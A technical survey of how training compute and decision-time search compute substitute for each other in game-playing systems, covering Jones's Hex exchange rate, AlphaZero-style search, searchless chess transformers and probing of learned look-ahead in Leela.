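# Trading training compute for search compute in game-playing and reasoning systems

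## Training compute, search compute and inner trial

Developers can strengthen a computer system that plays games, solves puzzles or answers questions either by training it for longer or by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Similarly, a chess player with two years of practice may find, after ten minutes of thought, the same move that a player with twenty years of practice can find at a glance.

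*Training compute* is the computation that developers use once, before a system is put to use, to fit its parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). *Search compute* is the computation the system uses at decision time on one problem, which papers on language models usually call test-time compute or inference compute. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) point out that performance depends closely on training compute, but that users can still improve it after training by using more compute on each answer, or use less and accept worse answers. The two kinds of compute can therefore replace each other to some extent, which raises the question of at what rate.

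### Counting operations

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A neural network consists of weighted connections, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates that running the network once on one input takes roughly two operations per connection. Training takes about three times as many operations per example, because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a study of language models, applies the same rule to text, estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the compute for generating text as 2 × parameters × words generated.

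A hypothetical network with a million connections needs 2 million operations to produce one answer. Training it on a billion examples takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting the compute used to produce the examples. If the network plays a board game and evaluates 64 positions before each move, each move takes 128 million operations.

These numbers vary so widely that researchers compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. The *exchange rate* between training and search compute is the number of orders of magnitude of search compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in the board game Hex, ten times more training compute made up for about fifteen times less search compute, a rate of about 1.2 (log₁₀ 15).

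Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a limited range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws curves through the mixes of training and inference compute that give the same capability. It cites Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that most single techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between the two. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives a slightly wider range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

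### Policy, value and tree search

A *policy network* is a neural network that maps a position directly to probabilities over moves, like a practised player who answers at once. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), uses the same network to produce a value, which estimates how the game will end. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) gives the value's scale, from +1 for a win through 0 for a draw to −1 for a loss, and describes the policy's probabilities as weights that the network assigns to moves at a "first glance".

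*Tree search* is the explicit exploration of possible continuations, with their outcomes scored and used to choose the move. AlphaZero's version starts from the current position and repeats one cycle many times. It follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated, runs the network on that position, and carries the resulting value back up the line, so that every move along the way has an updated average. To decide which move to follow next, a chess system built on the same plan by Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, picks the one with the highest sum

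$$Q(a) + 1.5\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here P(a) is the probability the policy gives move a, Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N is the number of visits to the position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well in the search, and the second favours moves that the policy rated highly but the search has rarely visited.

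Braun's example is a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy gives the pawn capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet alternative 0.2, so the first visit goes to the capture. After 16 visits to the position, the search has visited the capture 12 times and the quiet move 3 times. By now it has reached the dangerous reply, and the capture's average value has dropped to −0.2, against +0.1 for the quiet move. The sums are then about 0.08 for the capture and 0.40 for the quiet move, so the next visit goes to the quiet move. If this continues, the quiet move overtakes the capture in visits, and AlphaZero chooses its moves by visit count. The network has not changed, but its evaluations of positions a few moves later have outweighed its initial preference for the capture.

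### Elo and the gain curve

Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the odds of a win. If one player stands d points above the other, the expected score (a draw counts as half a win) is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a gap of 200 rating points, 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76% of the game points. A gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1.

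The Elo scale has no natural zero. Jones gives perfect play in Hex a rating of 0, so his weaker agents have negative ratings, while Braun uses a published calibration of the chess engine Stockfish. Hex and chess ratings are therefore not comparable. Even equal rating gaps in two games may not mean the same thing, since Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws compress the scale in high-level chess. Jones also points out that Elo ratings depend on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where that assumption fails, the ratings carry no information.

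A *gain curve* plots performance against search compute for one fixed, trained system. Braun's final network rated 1,658 when it played its policy's move without search. It reached 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first hundred searches added almost 800 points, and each later tenfold increase added less than the one before (469, 189, 137). Taken at face value, the gap between no search and 100,000 searches implies odds of nearly 10,000 to 1, which a match of a hundred games could not confirm. Braun got the ratings by playing each version against Stockfish at settings near that version's strength.

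Braun's horizontal axis counts visits rather than seconds, so a faster machine finishes earlier instead of searching more. Silver and colleagues plotted strength against thinking time, which is a fair unit for a tournament but a poor measure of how much search each program did, because in one second AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions and Stockfish 70 million.

### Paying once and paying every time

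Developers train a model once and can spread the compute that took over every later use, which is called *amortisation*. Search compute can't be spread this way, because each new problem needs a new search. Training the invented network above took as much compute as searching about 47 million moves. Search would therefore make up a negligible share of the network's total compute if it played a thousand moves, and nearly all of it if it played ten billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that a larger training run is justified for a model that will answer billions of queries, while a few very valuable queries can justify heavy computation on each.

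*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) makes this exact for language models. Suppose a developer could enlarge a model M-fold. Training and use would then both cost M times as much. A developer who keeps the small model instead, and puts everything saved into longer computation per question, can multiply the cost of use by

$$M + 3\,(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}$$

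where the two Ds are the amounts of text the model processes in training and in use, and the 3 is the ratio of six operations to two. With M = 14 and as much text in use as in training, the factor is 53. If the model will process only a hundredth as much text in use, the factor is above 3,900, and if it will process a hundred times as much, it is barely more than 14. The paper calls this an exchange rate as well, but it only tells a developer when two options cost the same. Whether they also perform the same is a matter for experiment.

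Jones had expected computation at decision time to be much less valuable than computation in training, and was surprised that the two replaced each other so easily. He suggests that this is because a search has to find a good answer for only one position, whereas training has to improve the answers for all the positions that might come up. That seems right, and it explains how 128 million operations of search can make a visible difference to a network trained with 6 × 10¹⁵.

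In AlphaZero-style systems, training compute and search compute also overlap, because the training examples come from games in which the program searched before every move. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to play those games and 64 next-generation chips to adjust the network. The adjustment moves the policy's probabilities towards the share of visits that each move received in the search. The move that a trained policy network picks without searching is therefore partly the result of many earlier searches. A system can benefit in this way from options tried out during training, even if it tries out none when choosing its current move.

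### Four ways of computing longer

Adding nodes to a search tree is the most transparent method. Each node is one more position the network has evaluated, and anyone can inspect the tree afterwards to see which continuations the program considered and how it scored them.

A second method is to run a recurrent network for more steps. The network carries an internal state from one step to the next and applies the same weights each time. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained one on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable, and gave it extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define these *thinking steps* as steps in which the agent repeatedly receives the same observation and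 the environment does not carry out the actions it proposes. Each step processes the internal state again, but an outside observer cannot see whether this examines a new option, improves an old one or does something else.

The simplest way to use more search compute with a language model is to have it answer the same question many times. Fifty attempts are more likely than one to include a correct answer, but this only helps if something, such as a vote, a checking program or a second model, can pick it out.

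The last way is longer written reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer text adds computation and a place to keep partial results. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* makes the model write more by appending "Wait," to its text. Developers can also combine the methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes trees whose nodes are partial solutions in text, where a fixed budget must be divided between more branches, longer branches and more accurate scoring.

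### Inner trial, plans and refinement

How much a system gains from extra computation is a separate question from what it does with it. In *inner trial*, a system generates candidate actions or answers internally, predicts and evaluates their outcomes, and uses the evaluation to choose what to do. Someone moving a sofa does this when she pictures it going through the doorway flat, realises it would catch on the frame, pictures it on end, and only then lifts it. Tree search qualifies because programmers designed it to work this way. A policy network on its own doesn't obviously qualify. The legal moves it ranks are candidates of a sort, but it can rank them without predicting what would follow from any of them.

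A *plan* is a represented sequence of future actions, whether or not the system compared alternatives. A commuter who has walked to the station the same way for years can list her next six turns without comparing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues stress the difference between having a plan and comparing alternatives because Guez and colleagues had credited their Sokoban agent with planning without saying precisely what that meant. They reserve "search" for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best, which is very close to inner trial as defined here.

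*Iterative refinement* is the repeated updating of one internal state towards a solution, without comparing separate candidates. People often remember where they parked this way, recalling first the north side, then the second level of the north side, then a spot by the lift, with each step adding detail to the same answer. Iterative refinement can be hard to distinguish from inner trial. A process that drafts a plan, detects a fault and changes the plan might count as either, depending on whether it predicted an outcome and whether it compared the old and new versions.

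Refinement also takes time, so more steps would help the person remembering the car park as well as the person with the sofa, and the two gain curves could look alike from outside. Guez and colleagues deliberately measured planning by behaviour and counted the ability to use extra thinking time as one of its marks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) object that other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour, and they look for plans inside the network. There are cases in Hex, chess, Go, Sokoban, mazes and language models where more computation at decision time improves results, and for some of these researchers have also examined the network's internal workings. The question is whether such a gain is reliable evidence that a system tries out options internally before it acts, or whether systems that don't do this show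 the same gain too often for the inference to hold.

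## Hex: how much search extra training replaces

An AlphaZero-style program searches explicitly, so an experimenter can set the search to any size and know how much compute each move uses. Jones (2021) used this to measure how training compute and search compute replace each other in Hex.

### The game and the agents

Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and the other the left and right edges. Stones never move, and a full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so there are no draws. With perfect play the first player wins, although *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) notes that the winning strategy is known only for boards up to 10×10.

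Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, so changing the size is a convenient way to adjust the difficulty. A 3×3 board has 9 cells and a 9×9 board has 81. Each cell can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, which gives about 20,000 arrangements on the small board and 4 × 10³⁸ on the large one, though many of them cannot occur in a game.

Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, each with a known amount of training compute. Pairs of snapshots played 1,024 games against each other, and he converted the results into Elo ratings. He set the zero of the scale at the rating of MoHex, a Hex program that plays perfectly on boards this small. A snapshot rated −400 should therefore win about one game in eleven against a perfect player.

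### What extra training buys

For each board size, Jones looked at the best rating that any snapshot had reached with a given amount of training compute. At first this frontier is flat, because agents with very little training play no better than at random. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches perfect play, where it has to stop. The slope is the same on every board, at about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. On the sloping part, the frontier is roughly

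$$\text{Elo} \approx 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,n + \text{constant}$$

where C is training compute and n is the width of the board. The 510 is Jones's fitted value (a check in his appendix gives 600, so the second digit shouldn't be taken seriously). The 430 follows from another of his results, that the compute needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold with each step in board size, since 510 × log₁₀ 7 is about 430. An agent on an 8×8 board will be about 430 points further from perfect play than an agent with the same training compute on a 7×7 board.

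Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, so perfect play on the largest board needs about 7⁶, or 118,000, times as much compute as on the smallest. The number of possible arrangements grows far more, by a factor of about 10³⁴, so what the agents learn must carry over to many positions they have never seen.

### Trading search for training

Every agent searched 64 nodes before each move, both in training and in the games that produced the ratings above. For the 9×9 board, Jones then tested the trained snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, leaving the networks unchanged. Larger searches made the same snapshot substantially stronger.

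On logarithmic axes, the most compute-efficient combinations of training and search for reaching a given rating lie close to a straight line. Along this line, ten times as much training reduces the search needed by a factor of about fifteen. The line continues until the search has shrunk to a single node.

Suppose a network needs a 512-node search to reach some rating. The table shows how much search a better-trained network of the same size would need to reach the same rating. These numbers are calculated from Jones's rate, not measured separately.

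| Training compute | Nodes searched per move for the same rating |
|---|---|
| 1× | 512 |
| 10× | 34 |
| 100× | 2.3 |
| 200× | 1 |

About 200 times as much training therefore replaces the whole search. A one-node search runs the network only on the current position, so the policy network picks the move without examining any continuation. We would then have two equally strong players, one examining 512 positions before each move and the other examining one, and we couldn't tell them apart from their results alone. Showing that a player gets stronger with more search wouldn't help either, because the better-trained network would presumably also improve with 512 nodes, unless it already plays perfectly.

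Conversely, ten times more search is worth about seven times more training, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones, together with Villalobos and Atkinson, for a range of 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. That essay is about language models, and a rate measured on a 9×9 Hex board with searches of at most 512 nodes is weak evidence for a claim about them.

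There are other reasons to treat the fifteenfold figure as approximate. All the agents trained with 64-node searches, and training with a different search might have given a different rate. The experiment code also has a known bug in how it calculates one of the search's constants, which probably affected the results. Both problems could easily change the figure, but I don't expect either to overturn the finding that the two kinds of compute replace each other smoothly over a wide range.

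### How training absorbs the search

Training can replace search mainly because AlphaZero's network learns to imitate AlphaZero's search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, generated its training data. In its self-play games, each search simulated 1,600 lines of play, and the program drew its move at random, with probabilities based on how often the search had visited each move. It stored each position for training, along with these probabilities and the final result of the game.

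The network's own outputs for the same position are a policy p and a value v. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write as follows (leaving out a small penalty on large weights):

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

The first term is small when the value correctly predicts who won. The second is smallest when the policy gives every move the same probability as the search did.

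Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a 64-node search then visits them 48, 12 and 4 times, so the search's probabilities are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. With natural logarithms, the second term is 0.85 before training and would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the policy matched the search exactly. The network would then give the first move a probability of 0.75 with one evaluation, where reaching that probability previously took 64.

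The next search uses this improved policy and value. It visits bad moves less often and evaluates positions more accurately, so it produces a better target for the next round of training. Each round stores some of the search's results in the network's weights, which helps explain how a heavily trained snapshot with one node can match a lightly trained one with 512.

However, training has to serve every position at once, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) provides some evidence about which positions benefit most from it. Neumann and Gros counted how often each position came up when agents played Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common item appears roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. Words in a language follow the same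 pattern. The agents' value estimates were most accurate for the most common positions and became less accurate as positions became rarer.

This is surprising, because the rarer positions are easier to solve. They mostly come late in the game, when few continuations remain, and a conventional solver needed far less time for them. So the network is least accurate in the positions where search needs the least compute. If the same holds in Hex, even a small search at decision time can correct errors that much more training would not.

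An earlier test by Neumann and Gros shows that the imitation can be very incomplete. They generated Connect Four positions by making random moves and compared trained networks' policies with perfect play. Even the largest networks were far from perfect, and the smallest did worse than a policy that gave every legal move equal probability. Yet with a 300-step search, the largest agents came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver. Trained agents rarely meet positions produced by random moves, so this test is harder on the policy than ordinary play. It suggests that a network can replace a search in the kinds of position it trained on and still need the search elsewhere.

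### A contest of random numbers

On Jones's frontier, an agent with twice the training compute of its opponent wins roughly two games in three. A simple model, which Jones credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins.

To see why, let one player draw n numbers and the other m, all from the same distribution. Any of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player therefore wins with probability

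$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

which means odds of n to m. With twice the draws the probability is 2/3. On the Elo scale, odds of n to m are a rating difference of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

and ten times the draws are worth exactly 400 points. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the same result as a baseline for language-model agents that make many independent attempts at a problem. It holds for any continuous distribution, so it makes no difference whether good draws are common or extremely rare.

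Jones's measured slope of about 500 is steeper than the 400 the model predicts. Taken literally, a slope of 510 points means that an agent with ten times the training compute should win at odds of 19 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and one with twice the compute should win 71% of its games. The slope of 600 in his appendix is even further from the prediction. The model is a fair approximation for one so crude, but the fit isn't close enough to be strong evidence for it.

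Jones suggests that, if the model is right, each agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player who finds the better strategy wins. He adds that, on his evidence, the resemblance could be luck. I think his caution is justified, because any process in which the odds of winning are proportional to compute will give the same slope, with or without a pool of strategies.

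The model is also hard to use as evidence of how an agent chooses a move, because the slope of 500 is for training compute. An agent that plays with a single node draws no "numbers" when it moves, so it would have drawn all of them during training. Even if the model fit perfectly, it would not show whether the agent tries out options before it moves.

The slope for search compute has to be inferred. If matching a 510-point gain from training takes 1.18 orders of magnitude more search, then ten times more search adds about 430 points, which is closer to 400. But if the gain from training is 600 points, the same calculation gives about 510, so the agreement with 400 may well be accidental.

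The model also assumes that the draws are independent. Liu and colleagues analyze a version in which a player commits early to one general approach and makes all its later draws from the range that approach allows. Extra draws still help, but eventually the quality of the initial commitment matters more, and two players whose compute differs by any fixed factor approach even odds. Jones's frontier stays straight until it reaches perfect play, so the advantage of extra compute doesn't shrink in this way. If compute in Hex does act like draws, a player with more of it doesn't seem to get stuck with its early choices.

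### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

Jones said he was keen to see whether other games behaved the same way. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. They varied network width from 4 to 256 neurons, repeated each training run with six random seeds, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

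In both games, Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until play was perfect. The linear relationship therefore isn't peculiar to Hex, but the slope was very different. Neumann and Gros express the slope as an exponent α, where an agent with k times its opponent's compute wins at odds of k to the power α. Multiplying α by 400 gives the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents, and the exponent for Hex is their estimate from Jones's data.

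| | Exponent α | Elo per tenfold training compute | Wins with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 520 | 71% |
| Random-number model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

So the random-number model doesn't generalise. In Connect Four and Pentago, ten times the compute has the same effect as only about 3.5 times the draws. The two games have the same exponent, although Pentago offers up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most 7. This led Neumann and Gros to suggest that games might fall into classes with a common exponent. They don't know why Hex differs. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while theirs all had the same depth. They also expect tuning to change their exponents, and consider the number of positions searched one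 of the settings most likely to matter.

An appendix to the same paper more directly addresses the trade-off between training and search. Neumann and Gros took fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes and gave each the same compute per move. A larger network needs more compute for each search step, so it got fewer steps, and the smallest networks could search up to a hundred times as much as the largest. Over much of the range, the larger networks still won. Past a certain size, their performance fell below the trend, and that size increased with the compute budget per move.

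When the budget per move was large, strength still rose as a power of network size, but with a much smaller exponent than when every agent had the same number of steps, so the extra search made up for part of the small networks' disadvantage. Neumann and Gros think this may be related to Jones's result, which seems plausible. But they traded search against network size among agents that had all finished training, and they didn't fit a rate between search and training compute. Their experiment is evidence of a trade-off in a second game, but provides little evidence about whether Jones's rate of fifteen for ten is typical.

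In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros found the same reversal in checkers in their later paper. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many games end in one of a small number of nearly empty positions. These positions appear in the training data as often as common openings do. In Oware, the largest networks evaluated these endings better than smaller networks did but evaluated the openings worse.

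That is a bad trade for a program that can search. Near the end of the game there are so few continuations that even a search without a trained network could find the best move, yet this is mainly where the larger networks had improved. Good judgement is most valuable in the opening. Neumann and Gros are cautious about the cause, because removing all late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. Still, Oware shows that extra training doesn't always replace search, since a larger training run can produce a weaker player.

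### Measurements since Jones

The straight line between Elo and log compute has held up outside board games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits it to agents that act alone in an environment. Because these agents have no opponents, the paper creates simulated two-player games between them. This extends Jones's result for training, but not for search.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) refitted the search gain curve of one of Jones's 9×9 snapshots with a formula that allows the slope to change. The refit used Jones's data, so it isn't a replication. Braun's gain curve for chess comes from one finished network, so it can't show how much search more training would have replaced. That would require testing networks at several stages of training with several sizes of search, as Jones did. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026)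 still cited Jones, and Neumann and Gros, for the relation between compute and strength in these games.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a trained Hex policy with search against the same policy without it, on a 13×13 board. In one training run, the version with search scored 91% with 100 simulations per move, 98% with 400 and 97.5% with 1,600. By the Elo formula, 100 simulations added about 400 points and 1,600 added about 640, so search clearly helps on a board larger than any Jones tried. The comparison doesn't vary training compute, so the paper gives no exchange rate between training and search compute.

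The same run included a player that chose its moves by a symbolic rule instead of a neural network. With a search of 100 simulations added, this player scored only 11.5% against its own unsearched version. It passed 50% between 400 and 800 simulations and won every game at 1,600. A small search can evidently replace the rule's choice with a worse move because it examines too little of the game. A test at 100 simulations alone would have shown no gain from search, even though the program was searching before every move.

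## Chess and Go: strength with search, without search and layer by layer

Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and search compute in Hex, on boards small enough for programs to play perfectly. Nobody has solved chess or Go, and in both games search still makes very well-trained networks much stronger.

### What search adds to a finished network

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered the same AlphaGo Zero network in a tournament with and without search. The version that searched for five seconds before each move reached a rating of 5,185. The version without search ran the network once per move, played the move with the highest probability and reached 3,055.

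No match could confirm a gap as large as 2,130 points, but match results do support smaller gaps on the same scale. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above the next strongest program, AlphaGo Master. That gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 in a match with longer thinking times.

Without search, the network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 with a search spread over many machines (176 graphics processors in this tournament). Much as in Hex, a better-trained network without search could nearly match an older program that used it. But the tournament included only one finished network without search, so its results don't show how much search a given amount of training can replace.

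*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), with and without search. Leela is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The table divides each gain by the number of times the search doubled, counting a move without search as one evaluation. It also includes the gain curve of Braun's chess network. The last column is calculated from the published ratings.

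| Network | Search per move | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | none to 5 seconds | 2,130 | about 150 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | none to 400 simulations | 693 | 80 |
| Leela (chess) | none to 400 simulations | 566 | 65 |
| Braun's network (chess) | none to 100 searches | 798 | 120 |
| | 100 to 1,000 | 469 | 141 |
| | 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 57 |
| | 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 41 |

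The figure for Go is rough because it relies on the speed of a smaller AlphaGo Zero network, which ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds would allow about 20,000 simulations, or 14 doublings from one simulation. The tournament network was larger and probably slower, so it would have completed fewer doublings in that time, making the gain per doubling somewhat higher.

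Diminishing returns are clearest in Braun's network, where doubling the number of searches adds about 140 points between 100 and 1,000 searches and about 40 points above 10,000. The figures for AlphaZero and Leela are averages over more than eight doublings, so the early doublings probably added more than the later ones. Frequent draws between strong players may explain some of the drop in gains.

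A program's strength also depends on how it distributes its search. Ruoss and colleagues ran the engine Stockfish 16 in two ways that take about the same total time. Its Elo rating was 2,711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, and 2,935 when it ran a single 1.5-second search on the whole position. A single search can drop bad moves early and spend the time on good ones, which here added 224 points. A figure for "Elo per doubling" therefore applies to a particular search procedure and network, not to chess in general.

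### Chess without search

In their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues used search to generate training data rather than to choose moves during play. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of each move's chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters in 16 layers.

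In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. AlphaZero with search solved almost the same share, 95.6%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

The network did much worse against other programs. It was rated 2,299 against bots on Lichess, and in the tournament it finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference between its results against humans and bots. Humans resign lost games while bots play on, the two groups rarely meet and so may not share a rating scale, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They claim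 grandmaster strength only against human opponents.

The network receives only the current position, not the game's history, which causes two weaknesses. It can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position for the third time and allow a draw. It also has trouble finishing won games. The training data gives every move that leads to a forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether the mate takes three moves or five. Since the network has no record of its earlier moves, it may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and eventually fail to win.

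For the Lichess games, Ruoss and colleagues worked around both problems. The program checked for repetitions before moving. In completely won positions, where the top five moves all had predicted values above 99%, it did use search, running Stockfish to confirm the evaluation and choose among those moves.

The player without search also uses a lot of compute at decision time. It runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Each run takes about 43 billion operations, at two operations per parameter for each of 79 input tokens, so choosing a move takes about 1.3 trillion. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and applies each of them at no more than 64 squares, so 400 simulations take at most 1.4 trillion operations. The player without search therefore uses about as much compute per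 move as AlphaZero with search, unless it reuses work between moves.

The program also compares moves by predicting the result of each legal move and picking the best. This comes close to trying out moves internally, although the program never examines a continuation. Ruoss and colleagues trained another version to name Stockfish's move directly. Among small networks, this version solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the version that compares moves solved 83.3%. But the direct version had far less training data, and a test with equal amounts of data suggests that this explains most of the gap.

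Later networks have improved on these results. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, describes a transformer designed for playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it beats theirs at a similar size with less computation. One version correctly judges a fortress (a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down) to be a draw. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless transformer, trained on moves chosen by Stockfish 17. But the strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, on a scale that can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

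### Look-ahead within a single pass

A network that plays well without an external search might work out future moves internally. Ruoss and colleagues mention that a transformer could carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters fixed, networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, and those with 2 or 4 layers solved about half. This result is consistent with an internal search, but also with any other computation that needs several stages.

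Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues list it as a convolutional network, but Jenner and colleagues describe it as a transformer. Each layer computes a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another.

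Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead would be useful. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those where a much smaller network gave the right moves a probability above 10%, those that Leela failed to solve, and those where the opponent's reply was hard to predict. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third in the sequence, counting both players' moves.

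Their first experiment used *activation patching*. They changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the right move became wrong but the smaller network's choice barely changed. They ran Leela on both positions and copied one square's activations in one layer from the run on the changed position into the run on the original. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, that square must have held information the network needed.

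In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, and this averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's choice of a knight move depends heavily on what it has computed about h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

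Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they cut only this one of the head's 4,096 connections between pairs of squares, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles (a drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%). Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

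Other heads follow the movement of one type of piece, for instance by connecting squares a knight's move apart. When the third move was a knight move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land, and did the same for bishops and rooks. In 60% of the longer puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

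Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from Leela's activations. Given the square of the first move, it predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the first probe was reading something Leela had learned to compute.

The patching and the cut connections show that the network uses the information the probe finds, which a probe alone could not establish. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore strong in these puzzles. It is weaker for ordinary chess positions, because the selection favoured forced sequences that Leela solves. In 83% of the puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

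Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested how far this look-ahead extends. Probes could still read the fifth move and, with low accuracy, the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move and seems to be close to the limit. The mechanism also depends heavily on the kind of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move lands on a different square. It also matters more when the sequence ends in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head had a large effect.

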